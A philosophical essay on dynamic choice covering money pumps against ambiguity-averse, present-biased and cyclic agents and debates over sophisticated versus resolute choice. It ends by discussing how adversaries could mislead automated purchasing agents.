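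The main further assumption, Learning Elimination, is that once an agent has learned something, its preference between two bets depends only on what they pay in the cases that are still possible. If you learn that the winning number in a lottery is either 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay for those numbers. The assumption concerns preferences after learning, so it does not rule out ambiguity aversion beforehand. Many theories that permit ambiguity aversion are compatible with it.

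Now suppose the agent will learn whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches red and tails matches black.

| Bet | Heads and red (match) | Tails and black (match) | Heads and black (no match) | Tails and red (no match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On heads | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| On tails | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

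If they match, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on red does, and tails pays exactly when black does. By Learning Elimination, the agent is then indifferent between heads and red, and between tails and black. If they do not match, heads pays exactly when black does, and tails pays exactly when red does.

After learning that the coin and the color do not match, the agent may like the bet on black at least as much as the bet on tails. If so, its original preference for tails over black disappears whichever way the news turns out. Otherwise, by completeness, it prefers tails to black. Tails now pays the same as red, and black the same as heads, so it must also prefer red to heads. In that case, its original preference for heads over red disappears whichever way the news turns out.

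Elga and Gustafsson call this a preference reversal even if the news leaves the agent indifferent, because a small fee is then enough to decide the agent's choice. They also show that an agent with these preferences cannot treat either piece of news as too improbable to matter.

Intuitively, the reversal happens because once the agent knows whether the coin and the ball match, a bet on the coin is in effect a bet on the ball's colour. The coin's odds are then no clearer than the ball's.

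The pump needs only three choice points. Suppose the agent's preference for heads over red is the one that disappears. The agent holds a bet on heads with a $1 fee, payable whatever happens. At the first point, it can pay another dollar to keep the bet and hear no news. If it doesn't, it will learn whether the coin and the ball match, then choose between keeping its bet and switching to a bet on red with no fee. That choice is the second or third point, depending on the news. Either way it will switch, because by then it will like red at least as much as heads, and switching saves a dollar. But at the first point it still prefers heads with $2 in fees to red with none, provided the fees are small enough. So it pays the extra dollar, though it could have kept the bet on heads for only the original $1 fee by hearing the news and declining to switch.

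Paying ends the sequence, as does either later choice, so Binmore's objection does not apply. Myopic and naive agents are exploited in a slightly different tree. The agent starts with a bet on red plus a small bonus. Before the news, it swaps this for a bet on heads, and after the news it swaps that for a bet on red without the bonus.

Earlier arguments covered fewer agents. Elga and Gustafsson credit Teddy Seidenfeld with a 1988 result against ambiguity-averse agents that use a stronger form of backward induction. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that naive ambiguity-averse agents can carry out dominated plans, but thought sophisticated choice would protect them.

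The new argument also has limits. It assumes complete preferences, so it does not apply to agents that leave some options unranked. Elga and Gustafsson do not claim that their two conditions capture every kind of ambiguity aversion. They exclude agents that use clarity only to break ties, since such agents would not pay for it. They also acknowledge that the step from exploitability to irrationality needs more support. One would have to show that suitable preferences without ambiguity aversion are safe from money pumps, and answer the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

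In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson defend ambiguity aversion against arguments of this kind. They think it can be reasonable to value known chances for their own sake, and that someone who does will naturally avoid some information. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown mix, and you bet on red if a fair coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Your chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the mix, until you see how the coin landed. After that you have an ordinary bet with unknown chances. They argue that treating your wish not to look as irrational assumes that caring about known chances was irrational from the start.

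They therefore reject Reduction, the principle that an agent should rank plans in the same way as it ranks one-off options with the same payoffs. A sophisticated agent knows that news will change how ambiguous its bets are, and may value a plan differently for that reason. In the three-point tree, this suggests that the agent pays the extra dollar for a bet with clear odds, because hearing the news would make the odds unclear. But if the agent heard the news and kept the bet, it would be a dollar richer however the coin and the ball turned out. Whether it has wasted the dollar depends on whether knowing its chances is worth something apart from what it wins.

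### The price of a lock

In the two-payment example, the agent's preference reverses because time passes, while its evidence stays the same. A naive agent swaps twice and loses $20 in fees. A sophisticated agent foresees the second swap. At time 0 it would rather keep the $100 than make both swaps, so it refuses the first one and pays no fees.

The agent still misses the outcome it most wanted at time 0, which was to swap once and keep the $150, because it expects that it would swap back. Suppose the dealer now offers, for a further $10, a lock that prevents it from swapping back.

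| What the agent does | What it gets | Value at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps, then swaps back | $100 at time 1, less $20 in fees | 35 |
| Refuses the first swap | $100 at time 1 | 50 |
| Swaps and buys the lock | $150 at time 2, less $20 in fees | 55 |
| Swaps and later declines to swap back | $150 at time 2, less $10 in fees | 65 |

The agent buys the lock. It would have paid up to $15 for it, although it could have had the same result for free by not swapping back. This plan is dominated, but the agent has at least exchanged its original claim for one it values more.

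If the agent starts with the $150 instead, the lock produces a money pump in the strict sense. The agent knows that without the lock it will pay $10 at time 1 to swap the $150 for the earlier $100. At time 0 it values that outcome at 50 minus 5, or 45. It values keeping the $150 at 65, after subtracting the $10 price of the lock. It therefore buys the lock and ends up with what it had at the start, minus $10, though it could have kept the $150 for free by refusing both the lock and the later swap.

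Foresight can still be well worth having. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies agents that multiply immediate costs and rewards by a factor b greater than 1. The agent in the two-payment example behaves as if b = 2, because halving all later costs and rewards has the same effect on its choices as doubling the immediate ones.

Suppose such an agent has to write a report that will take 4 hours on Thursday, 6 on Friday or 9 on Saturday. On Thursday, 4 hours of immediate work feel like 8, so a naive agent plans to spend 6 hours on Friday. On Friday those 6 hours feel like 12, so it waits again and spends 9 hours on Saturday. A sophisticated agent realises on Thursday that waiting would mean 9 hours on Saturday. Since 9 is more than 8, it writes the report at once. If Friday were the deadline, though, even the sophisticated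 agent would wait and spend 6 hours instead of 4, because predicting its bias correctly doesn't stop the bias from affecting what it wants now.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than b times the lowest possible cost, however long or complicated the task. A naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. That would happen here if the deadline kept moving back and each day of delay multiplied the work by 1.5.

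The proof works backwards from the end of the task. At each step, the agent chooses the move with the lowest apparent cost, which is b times the move's immediate cost plus the true cost of what the agent will do afterwards. Suppose that from every later point, the agent's true cost is at most b times the minimum. Then the first move of the lowest-cost plan has an apparent cost of at most b times the minimum from the present point. The move the agent chooses has an apparent cost no higher than that, and its true cost cannot exceed its apparent cost, so the same bound holds from the present point.

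Foresight can make an agent pay more. Suppose an agent with b = 2 can pay either 100 now and 1 later, or nothing now and 201.8 later. If it pays the 100, it will have a chance to postpone the remaining payment of 1 and pay 1.9 instead, which it will take. A naive agent overlooks this, so it weighs the cost of the first option at 201, chooses it and ends up paying 101.9. A sophisticated agent correctly weighs that cost at 201.9, so it chooses the second option and pays 201.8, almost twice as much, because it foresaw a lapse that would have cost only 0.9.

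The bound on costs also requires the agent to know how biased it is. An agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive one, while an agent that overestimates it has a cost of at most the minimum multiplied by its estimate of b. All these results assume the agent knows which choices are coming, and that assumption may fail if someone else controls its forecasts.

When the agent is collecting rewards instead of incurring costs, the naive agent can do better than the sophisticated one. Suppose an agent with b = 2 may take one payment, which is $100 today, $150 tomorrow, $225 the next day or $337.50 on the last day. The naive agent plans to wait for the last day but gives in one day early and gets $225. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would give in on the third day. Waiting on the second day would therefore bring only $225, which is less than the $300 that an immediate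 $150 feels like, so it would give in then too. By the same reasoning, it takes $100 today. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the greatest possible reward, while a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share. Locks are especially useful in these tasks, because removing even a small fraction of the agent's possible moves beforehand can improve its worst-case share exponentially.

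## Keeping to a plan: what resolute choice prevents and whether it is rational

A sophisticated agent pays for a lock because it expects to abandon its plan otherwise. In the two-payment example, it could save that $10 if it could rely on itself to turn down the second swap. Advocates of resolute choice think an agent can rely on itself in this way, and that doing so is rational.

A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even when it would have chosen differently without the plan. In the two-payment example, that plan is to swap once and keep the $150, so the agent pays $10 for the first swap. At time 1 it would rather pay another $10 to swap back, but it sticks to the plan and declines. It ends with $150 less $10, whereas the sophisticated agent with its lock ends with $150 less $20.

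Resolute choice also stops the money pumps that work on agents with foresight. A resolute agent that starts with the $150 keeps it and buys no lock. When the dean's offers begin with the $20 payment, a resolute candidate plans to refuse all three and keeps both contract A and the $20. The third offer is the hardest to refuse, because it is a free swap to contract C, which the candidate prefers to A.

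### A bargain between present and later selves

McClennen set out the theory in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He thinks of an agent that chooses over time as a series of selves. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". McClennen requires the arrangement to be intrapersonally optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for every self. Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that McClennen also uses this requirement to explain why a later self would cooperate. It will do so if it too would be worse off without the arrangement.

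In the two-payment example, whether the later self gains depends on what the agent would otherwise have done.

| The agent starts with | Lock on offer? | A sophisticated agent ends with | A resolute agent ends with | Result the time-1 self prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | No | $100 | $150 less $10 | Sophisticated |
| $100 | Yes | $150 less $20 | $150 less $10 | Resolute |
| $150 | No | $100 less $10 | $150 | Sophisticated |
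| $150 | Yes | $150 less $10 | $150 | Resolute |

Resolute choice saves both selves the price of a lock when one is on offer. When none is, the later self would rather have had the earlier payment, but the time-0 self gets its way, which Jaffray calls the dictatorship of the initial self. McClennen's argument that both selves benefit therefore supports keeping to the plan only when a lock is on offer.

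Lotito models the idea as a game between two players, who could also be two selves taking turns. Player 1 can stop the game at once with outcome d, or continue. Player 2 can then stop it with outcome c, or continue, after which player 1 chooses between a and b. From best to worst, player 1 ranks the outcomes b, a, d, c, and player 2 ranks them a, d, c, b. By backward induction, player 1 would choose b at the last move, so player 2 would stop with c. Player 1 therefore stops at once with d. Both players prefer a to d. Resolute players reach a, but only if player 1 gives up b at the last move. Lotito also finds games in which two different outcomes are better for both players than the one sophisticated players reach. McClennen's condition doesn't determine which of the two to aim for, and Lotito suggests that the players would have to bargain over it.

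### Locks, habits and new preferences

An agent might decline the second swap for reasons other than resoluteness. A lock makes swapping back impossible, as when Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Milder devices leave the option open but make it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a retirement scheme that penalizes withdrawals and a promise to a friend by someone who hates breaking promises.

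An agent with a habit of never reversing a trade would also decline, but it would do so even in decision trees where the best plan includes a reversal. Or the agent might decline because it has come to care about keeping its plans for their own sake. If it cares enough, it prefers to decline at time 1, so it doesn't need resoluteness to overcome a preference for swapping. A strictly resolute agent could swap back for the ordinary fee, and would if it had made no plan, but it declines because of the plan.

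The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) helps to separate these cases. A billionaire offers you $1 million if he finds at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you in the morning, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. By the afternoon you will already have been paid or not, so drinking would only make you ill. Since you know this, you expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend something you are confident you won't do.

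A precommitment would solve the problem. If you signed a contract to pay a friend $2 million unless you drank the toxin, you would have an excellent reason to drink it. Kavka rules out both such incentives and hypnotists. A habit would not earn the money, because someone who absent-mindedly drinks whatever is in front of them may expect to drink the toxin but has not formed an intention to. A new desire or fear could earn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who superstitiously fears being jinxed if they take the money and do not drink, and who could therefore easily intend to drink. A resolute agent, who has no such fear, intends to drink because drinking is part of the best plan. It gets the million and then drinks the toxin, although it would rather not.

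McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier accept this result and think rationality requires drinking the toxin. Many others find that incredible, even though, according to the same encyclopedia entry, most philosophers agree that the self-torturer should stop at some tolerable setting. Michael Bratman, a philosopher who also defends keeping to plans, distinguishes the two cases by asking how you will see things when the plan is complete. A self-torturer who keeps moving up will regret it bitterly, but someone who takes the million and pours the toxin away probably won't. By this test, the agent in the two-payment example should decline to swap back, since at time 2 it will probably be glad to have $150 instead of the $90 it would have got by giving in.

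Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans matter so much even for the self-torturer. They think the self-torturer only has to stop at an acceptable setting, and need not have chosen it beforehand. This seems right when many stopping points would be acceptable, but it helps less in the two-payment example, where there is only one chance to give in.

### Judging the procedure instead of the act

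Gauthier (1994) defends resoluteness in *Assure and Threaten* with a story adapted from David Hume. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's a week later, and you would both do better to harvest together. Your neighbour will help you only if they expect help in return, and they can tell when you are lying. You are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, so your reputation does not matter to you. Once your neighbour has helped, helping them back will only leave you worse off. If you always choose whatever has the best consequences from then on, you know that you will not help, so you cannot sincerely say that you will, and you harvest alone.

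Gauthier concludes that this way of deliberating is mistaken. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well our lives go, including the actions it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On this view, an action is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it, even if another action would have better consequences at the time.

A critic could accept that you should become someone who returns the favour, but insist that returning it is still irrational, just as a false belief may be useful to you without being true. Gauthier replies that no standard for single actions corresponds to truth for beliefs. On his view, you care about how your life goes, and your way of deliberating is a means to that. He claims that his account is better than the critic's because it doesn't make rational deliberation self-defeating, but he doesn't claim that the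 critic's position is contradictory. Someone who thinks that a rational act must have the best available consequences can therefore reject his account without contradicting themselves.

Gauthier thinks you should honour an assurance only if you expect that honouring it will leave you better off than if you had never given it. On this view, if you rashly promise to meet someone tomorrow and then remember that you need the time to prepare for an important interview, you should stay at home. But if you offer $100 for something that is worth that much to you, and later realise that the seller would have taken $50, you should still pay the $100.

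Applied to plans, this rule gives the same verdicts on the two-payment example as McClennen's condition. If no lock is on offer, an agent that started with the $100 thinks at time 1 that it would have done better to make no plan and keep its money, so the rule lets it swap back. If it would otherwise have bought a lock, it should keep to the plan. Gauthier admits that because people deliberate from changing points in time, no account can ensure that acting on your reasons always makes your life go as well as possible.

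Resolute choice may help even an agent whose preferences are faultless. In the endless series of ever-better offers, an agent loses money only if it never stops accepting. Gustafsson tentatively recommends refusing the first offer. He argues that any later stopping point would be arbitrary, and that the agent would have no reason to stop when it got there. A resolute agent could plan to stop after a thousand offers, do so, and keep the money.

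### Risk-averse agents and risks already run

Defenders of preferences that violate expected utility theory have a particular interest in resolute choice. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends agents that give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. If a gamble offers a better outcome with probability p and a worse one otherwise, such an agent values it at

u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)],

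where the function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example is Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². She values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 25 instead of 50.

Rhoda can have the Allais preferences. Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2 for her, and she faces the version of Raiffa's urn where an orange ball pays $1 million. Planning to take the sure million after a white ball is worth 1 to her. Planning to gamble gives her a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, which she values at 0.99² + 0.10², or 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. But once a white ball is drawn, the gamble is worth 2 · (10/11)², or about 1.65, to her, so she prefers to gamble.

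Briggs argues that foresight alone does not save Rhoda. In terms of the urn, suppose she can either choose before learning the colour of the ball, or accept a small bonus and choose afterwards. A sophisticated Rhoda knows that she would gamble if she learned that the ball was white. A small enough bonus does not make up for this, so she turns it down and takes the certain million. Yet she could have had both by accepting the bonus and then taking the million whatever the colour, so the plan she carried out is dominated.

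Buchak agrees that choosing a dominated plan is irrational if the better plan was available. But she denies that the million with the bonus was available to a sophisticated Rhoda, because Rhoda could never choose it. At the start, Rhoda could choose only whether to learn the colour, and afterwards she would have gambled. Briggs replies that Rhoda could have taken each step, so the plan was available even if she could never choose all of it at once.

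According to Buchak, the answer depends on what an agent is. If Rhoda is a series of separate selves, each can influence later ones only as she might influence other people, by offering rewards or removing options. A bad result is then like the one in Lotito's game, where each player does the best they can given what the other will do, so the result is unfortunate but nobody has been irrational. If Rhoda is a single agent extended over time, it would be odd for her to treat her own future choices as facts she can't change. Resolute choice then makes more sense, and a resolute Rhoda gets both the million and the bonus. Buchak does not decide between these views, and insists only that critics should not combine sophisticated choice with the claim that the better plan was available. Her answer may show that a sophisticated Rhoda is not irrational, but Rhoda still doesn't get the bonus.

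Machina's defence goes further because, as Lotito explains, he rejects separability, the assumption that an agent should treat the rest of a decision tree as a new tree. On his view, Rhoda may still take account of the orange balls after drawing a white one, because she has already run that risk. She can then keep valuing the two plans at 1 and 0.9901, so she prefers to take the million as planned.

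His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The coin lands heads, so Abigail is to get the treat, and the mother now prefers giving it to her. This seems reasonable, even though the coin can no longer land tails. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly, so the past matters only because it changes what the mother can now bring about. His reply seems right for the mother, but it is harder to see what the orange balls could add to Rhoda's million dollars.

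### Gustafsson's case against resoluteness

Gustafsson considers a resolute agent at the point where it would otherwise abandon its plan. Either it still prefers to deviate and acts against that preference, its preferences have changed, or it can no longer deviate. He thinks none of these possibilities rescues cyclic preferences.

Suppose the candidate still prefers C to A at the third offer. Gustafsson assumes that the description of a final outcome includes everything the agent cares about, so this preference already reflects any value the candidate places on plans. He also assumes that it is irrational to choose against such a preference, which makes keeping A irrational. Gauthier would reject the second assumption, because the candidate gets A instead of A− only by deliberating in a way that includes a willingness to refuse C. Gustafsson answers that A− is no longer an option at the third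 offer. The candidate is choosing between A and C, and prefers C. Both sides agree about what the candidate gains and gives up, but they disagree about whether rationality applies to single choices or to ways of choosing.

Suppose the candidate's preferences changed when they adopted the plan, so that they now like A best. They can then refuse every offer without acting against a preference. But Gustafsson thinks this supports his argument, because the candidate had to give up the cyclic preferences to be safe. For the same reason, he isn't worried by evidence that real people don't let themselves be pumped indefinitely. He adds that changing one's preferences is an option that was not in the original tree. If that option had a large enough downside, the candidate would reject it and face the original scheme again.

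Buchak's distinction offers a partial reply. She accepts that a naive Rhoda is irrational but denies that this makes Rhoda's preferences irrational, since Rhoda can choose better. The candidate might also change their preferences for this series of offers and then return to the old ones, which would be little evidence that they had seen anything wrong with the old ones. Bratman has moved closer to this option in later work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that an agent may be under rational pressure to change its present preferences, so that keeping to the plan need not mean acting against them.

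If adopting a plan makes the agent unable to deviate, Gustafsson thinks the agent has in effect tied itself to the mast. Binding itself this way is also an extra option that could carry a price. He also finds this implausible as an account of planning, since people can normally break the plans they make.

The agent might instead care about keeping its plans, or about not being a money pump. The candidate can then prefer keeping A and sticking to the plan over taking C and abandoning it. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about such things for their own sake. The candidate had reasons for adopting the plan, but by the third offer those reasons no longer apply, and having made a decision is not a further reason to act on it. He also rejects the wish not to be a money pump, because an opportunity the candidate has already lost is a sunk cost.

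A defender may ask why someone can rationally care about a professor's title but not about keeping to their own decisions. The philosopher Robert Nozick disputed that we should always ignore sunk costs. Gustafsson admits that he is limiting what people may rationally prefer, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. But his opponents need limits too. As Buchak points out, if theorists may describe outcomes as finely as they like, they can attribute almost any utilities to an agent. Almost any series of choices would then count as rational.

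Rabinowicz has proposed an intermediate policy, which Gustafsson also discusses. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate, so it never acts against its preferences. This doesn't help in the two-payment example or against the dean, because in both cases the agent prefers to deviate. It also gives little protection to an indifferent agent, since an exploiter can break the tie by adding a cent. The policy matters more for an agent with a preferential gap, which is a pair of options that it neither ranks nor regards as equally good. A small improvement to one of them need not settle the choice.

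Gustafsson objects that if the agent has no preference for keeping to the plan, it's hard to see why deviating would be irrational. Bratman would answer that people cannot get the benefits of planning unless they give some weight to plans that have nothing wrong with them. Rabinowicz may not need to settle whether deviating is irrational. According to Gustafsson, Rabinowicz stresses that an agent can rationally expect to keep to its plan, and a sophisticated agent can take that expectation into account when it chooses.

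### Computing a resolute plan

An agent willing to keep to the best plan still has to find it. Backward induction is fast because it deals with each choice point once and considers only what can still happen. It also finds the plan that is best at the outset if the agent maximises expected utility, but it may not for other agents. Comparing all the plans directly soon becomes impractical, since a tree with 30 choice points and two options at each can contain more than a billion plans.

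Jaffray shows the difficulty with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black, or to one that pays $100 on yellow, even if the black or yellow bet comes with a few extra dollars. Before a fair coin lands, the agent can take a ticket that pays a sure $1, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball drawn is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning the $100 is one in three, whatever the mix of black and yellow. Alternatively, the agent can wait for the coin to land and then choose between the bet on red and a sure $2 plus a bet that pays $100 on black (after heads) or yellow (after tails).

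A sophisticated agent foresees that it will bet on red once the coin has landed, so it takes the ticket, which has the same odds as red and pays an extra dollar. A resolute agent instead plans to wait and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, and it carries out the plan. It wins the $100 in exactly the same cases as it would with the ticket, and in every case it ends up a dollar richer than the sophisticated agent.

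Suppose we now remove the ticket and replace the yellow bet after tails with another bet on black. The best plan is then to bet on red both times, because betting on black however the coin lands has unclear odds. If the coin lands heads, the agent faces the same two bets as in the original tree, but it should now choose red instead of black. It cannot work this out from the remaining choices, because the answer depends on what it would have been offered after tails. A resolute agent therefore has to remember parts of the tree that it can no longer reach, or at least the plan it based on them. A programmer cannot check the agent's choice after heads by looking only at that part of the tree.

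Jaffray's solution uses backward induction only as an aid. He assigns probabilities to the events more or less arbitrarily, finds the plan with the highest expected gain by ordinary backward induction, and repeats this with other probabilities. Each plan found this way is undominated. The agent then discards every move that belongs to none of these plans and solves the smaller tree by backward induction, using its own preferences. Such an agent never pays to return to an earlier position or to avoid information, because no undominated plan includes such a payment.

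However, the agent may combine moves from different plans and end up with a dominated one. In one of Jaffray's trees, the agent must choose move 1 or 2 after one event and move 3 or 4 after another. One undominated plan combines 1 with 4, and another combines 2 with 3. The agent chooses 1 and 3, although 2 and 4 would have paid more whatever happened. In a stricter version, the agent works backwards but at each point considers only complete continuations of the plans Jaffray has generated. It always ends up with an undominated plan, though perhaps not the one it would have liked best in the tree.

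Jaffray assumes that later selves will cooperate to some extent, but he thinks it unrealistic to expect them to make any sacrifice, however large, for an undominated plan. In a further version of his procedure, each self rejects any plan that it values at more than a fixed amount below the plan it prefers. In the two-payment example, the time-1 self values declining the second swap at 75 and accepting it at 90, so it would cooperate only if the limit were at least 15. The procedure fails if every undominated plan is rejected by at least one self.

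### A machine built to keep its plans

Jaffray considers the fundamental problem with resolute choice to be psychological, since it is unclear why later selves should cooperate. He suggests they may do so because they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. A conventional computer program doesn't need such motives, because a programmer can store the purchasing agent's plan and have the software carry it out whatever offers arrive. Developers have less control over a system that learns its behaviour in training, but there too the obstacle is engineering rather than human weakness of will.

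Building the agent this way also weakens one of Gustafsson's objections. He treats changing one's preferences, or binding oneself, as an extra option in the decision tree that might have a price. If the developer made the agent resolute before the dealer appeared, the agent has no such option to choose or pay for.

His main objection remains. If the software never evaluates the second swap, the agent resembles one with a lock or a habit. If the software values swapping back at 90 and keeping the $150 at 75, and a separate rule then makes the agent follow the plan, the agent acts against its own ranking, as a resolute person would. If its real preference is instead defined as whatever finally determines its action, then its preferences changed when it adopted the plan, and Gustafsson will say that it had to give up the original ones to avoid a loss. A developer can build such an agent, but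 that does not show that its choice at time 1 is rational.

The developer, however, is choosing how the agent will make decisions, and has every reason to judge that method by its overall results, as Gauthier recommends. An owner who would rather end up with $140 than $130 can prefer the resolute agent to the sophisticated one with its lock, even if Gustafsson is right about the choice at time 1. The developer will also need something like Gauthier's exception for foolish assurances, because an agent that never reconsiders will carry out even a plan it made by mistake or because someone misinformed it. But an agent that reconsiders whenever it would now prefer something else is not resolute. One possible rule is to let the agent drop a plan when it learns something the plan did not cover, such as that the road is flooded, but not merely because time has passed or the ball has turned out to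 be white.

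## When someone else controls the agent's forecasts or its plan

The arguments for sophisticated and resolute choice assume that the agent knows its whole decision tree from the start. Verbeek notes in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007) that we can expect each stage of a plan to remain acceptable only if no unforeseen information arrives. Someone who controls what the agent hears can supply such information, true or false, or mislead the agent before it plans.

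Philosophers usually set these cases aside because even a fully rational agent can lose to someone who knows more, as Rabinowicz (2014) points out in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*. But when a purchasing agent loses this way, its owner still loses the money. The new versions of the two-payment example in this section are illustrations that do not come from the literature.

### Inventing or hiding a temptation

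Suppose the two-payment agent uses sophisticated choice and already holds the claim to $150. A lock seller falsely tells it that a dealer will come at time 1 and offer to swap the $150 for the earlier $100, for the usual $10 fee. The agent predicts that it would accept. At time 0, it values that result at 45 and keeping the $150 with a $10 lock at 65, so it buys the lock. No dealer comes, and the agent has spent $10 on protection it did not need.

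To sell the lock, the seller only needs to convince the agent that the dealer is likely enough to come. If the agent thinks the dealer will come with probability p, going without the lock is worth 75 − 30p. The agent therefore buys the $10 lock whenever p is above one third, and would pay up to $30 if it were certain the dealer would come.

The false warning works only on an agent that has good reason to distrust its later self, so it fails against agents that choose in the other ways. A myopic agent ignores later offers, a naive agent assumes it will keep the $150, and a resolute agent can rely on itself to keep it. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 does not need a lock either, because it would turn the dealer down.

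The opposite lie also works. Suppose the agent starts with the $100, and the dealer promises to make one offer and never return. The agent sees no need for a lock and pays $10 to trade the $100 for the $150. At time 1 the dealer comes back, and the agent pays another $10 to reverse the trade. It ends up with the original $100 minus $20 in fees, just as a naive agent would.

### Planting a plan or dislodging one

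A resolute agent that never reconsiders would buy no lock and would turn the returning dealer away. But an adversary can also interfere with the plan itself. Suppose the dealer says that the later claim will pay $150, when it will really pay $60. The agent pays $10 for the claim and plans to keep it. At time 1 it learns the truth and could swap back for another $10. Because it never reconsiders, it keeps the claim and ends with $50 after the first fee. A myopic agent would have swapped back and ended with $80 after both fees.

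An agent that reconsiders when it hears news avoids this loss but can suffer another. If the claim will pay $150, the dealer can falsely say at time 1 that it will pay only $60. An agent that believes this gives up $150 for $90. The amounts below leave out the $10 that the agent paid at time 0.

| The claim really pays | What the agent hears at time 1 | Never reconsiders | Reconsiders and believes the news |
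|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | Nothing new | $150 | $150 |
| $60 | It will pay $60 | $60 | $90 |
| $150 | It will pay $60 | $150 | $90 |
| $60 | Nothing new | $60 | $60 |

If the report is true with probability q, the claim is worth 150 − 90q dollars on average, so the agent should take $90 for it only if q is above two thirds. At even odds, keeping the claim is worth $105 on average. If the agent could first find out whether the report is true, it would get $90 half the time and $150 the other half, or $120 on average, so checking is worth up to $15.

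These sums use the agent's time-0 ranking of the payments. At time 1, when it halves only the later payment, it prefers to swap back even if the claim will pay the full $150. This is a problem for any rule that lets the agent reconsider its plan after news and then decide by its present preferences. The dealer could truthfully announce that the claim will pay $149. The agent would reconsider, compare 74.5 with 90, and pay for the second swap. It would lose $20 in fees even though no one lied to it at time 1.

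### When to reconsider

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for making plans. People have limited time to think, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. A plan that they kept reconsidering would neither save them time nor help them coordinate.

New information calls for reconsideration if it shows that you cannot do what you planned, but not if it gives you a further reason to do it. Other facts fall in between because they only weaken the case for the plan, as when you have chosen the theatre over a piano concert and then find that the theatre tickets cost more than you expected. Bratman says reconsidering is worthwhile only if the gain from changing the plan would exceed the cost of thinking again. When the agent's claim turns out to pay $60, swapping back gains $30, which would justify spending $5 on reconsidering.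 If the claim turned out to pay $85, swapping back would gain only $5, which would not justify spending $8 on reconsidering.

Since nobody can do this sum every time, Bratman judges habits instead. On his view, you may reasonably stick to a plan without further thought if you do so from a habit that serves you well enough in the long run. But if changing the plan is obviously worth the trouble, he thinks you must reconsider, unless you have a special reason to distrust your own judgment. Otherwise you would be following a habit for its own sake, much as the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of worshipping rules.

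Bratman doesn't discuss adversaries, but his qualification about distrust matters more when they are present. A convincing lie makes it seem obvious that the agent should change its plan, so an agent that knows others may be trying to mislead it always has reason for some distrust.

The philosopher Richard Holton concentrates on temptation. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* defines a resolution as an intention meant to stand firm against desires you expect to have later. It gives you a reason not to reconsider when those desires prompt you to. Once you do reconsider, the resolution is only one factor among many and may well be outweighed. Holton therefore thinks strength of will consists mainly in not reconsidering.

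His lecture notes, *Strength of Will* (2009), defend this with the example of a ship under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. You could work out the attacker's exact position and fire one missile. But you expect further attacks, so you decide to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the time comes, and you turn your attention elsewhere. If you reconsidered, you might find that a single missile would do. It is still rational not to reconsider, because the plan was meant to save time.

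Holton allows you to drop a resolution if you become convinced that it rested on a false premise, as long as the conviction isn't just a rationalisation produced by the temptation. In the two-payment example, the dealer can supply the rationalisation with a report that the claim will pay only $60, which arrives just when the agent most wants the earlier payment.

*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can defeat an intention not to reconsider as easily as it defeats the original intention. This seems a serious problem for people. A developer could avoid it for an AI agent by putting the rule against reconsidering in separate software that the agent cannot change, although someone could still feed that software false information.

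Bratman later proposed the regret test, which depends on how the agent will feel at the end. In notes for the preceding lecture, Holton responds with the case of Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows lasting commitment to whichever he is with. Yuri would do better to settle with either of them, but he may be content with both choices or regret both, so the test cannot give him a reason to stay. The test is even harder to use when an adversary misleads the agent about the payments, because the agent will then also be wrong about what it will regret.

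Ginet suggests a more useful distinction in a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. Someone who resolves to resist a temptation expects that any later change of mind would be a mistake, whereas someone who resolves to drink Kavka's toxin expects the later judgment against drinking it to be correct. We can extend this idea to news by asking whether the agent, when it adopted the plan, would have wanted to act on the information if it turned out to be true. The two-payment agent would have wanted to act on news of a $60 payout, but not on news of a $149 payout or on the mere arrival of time 1.

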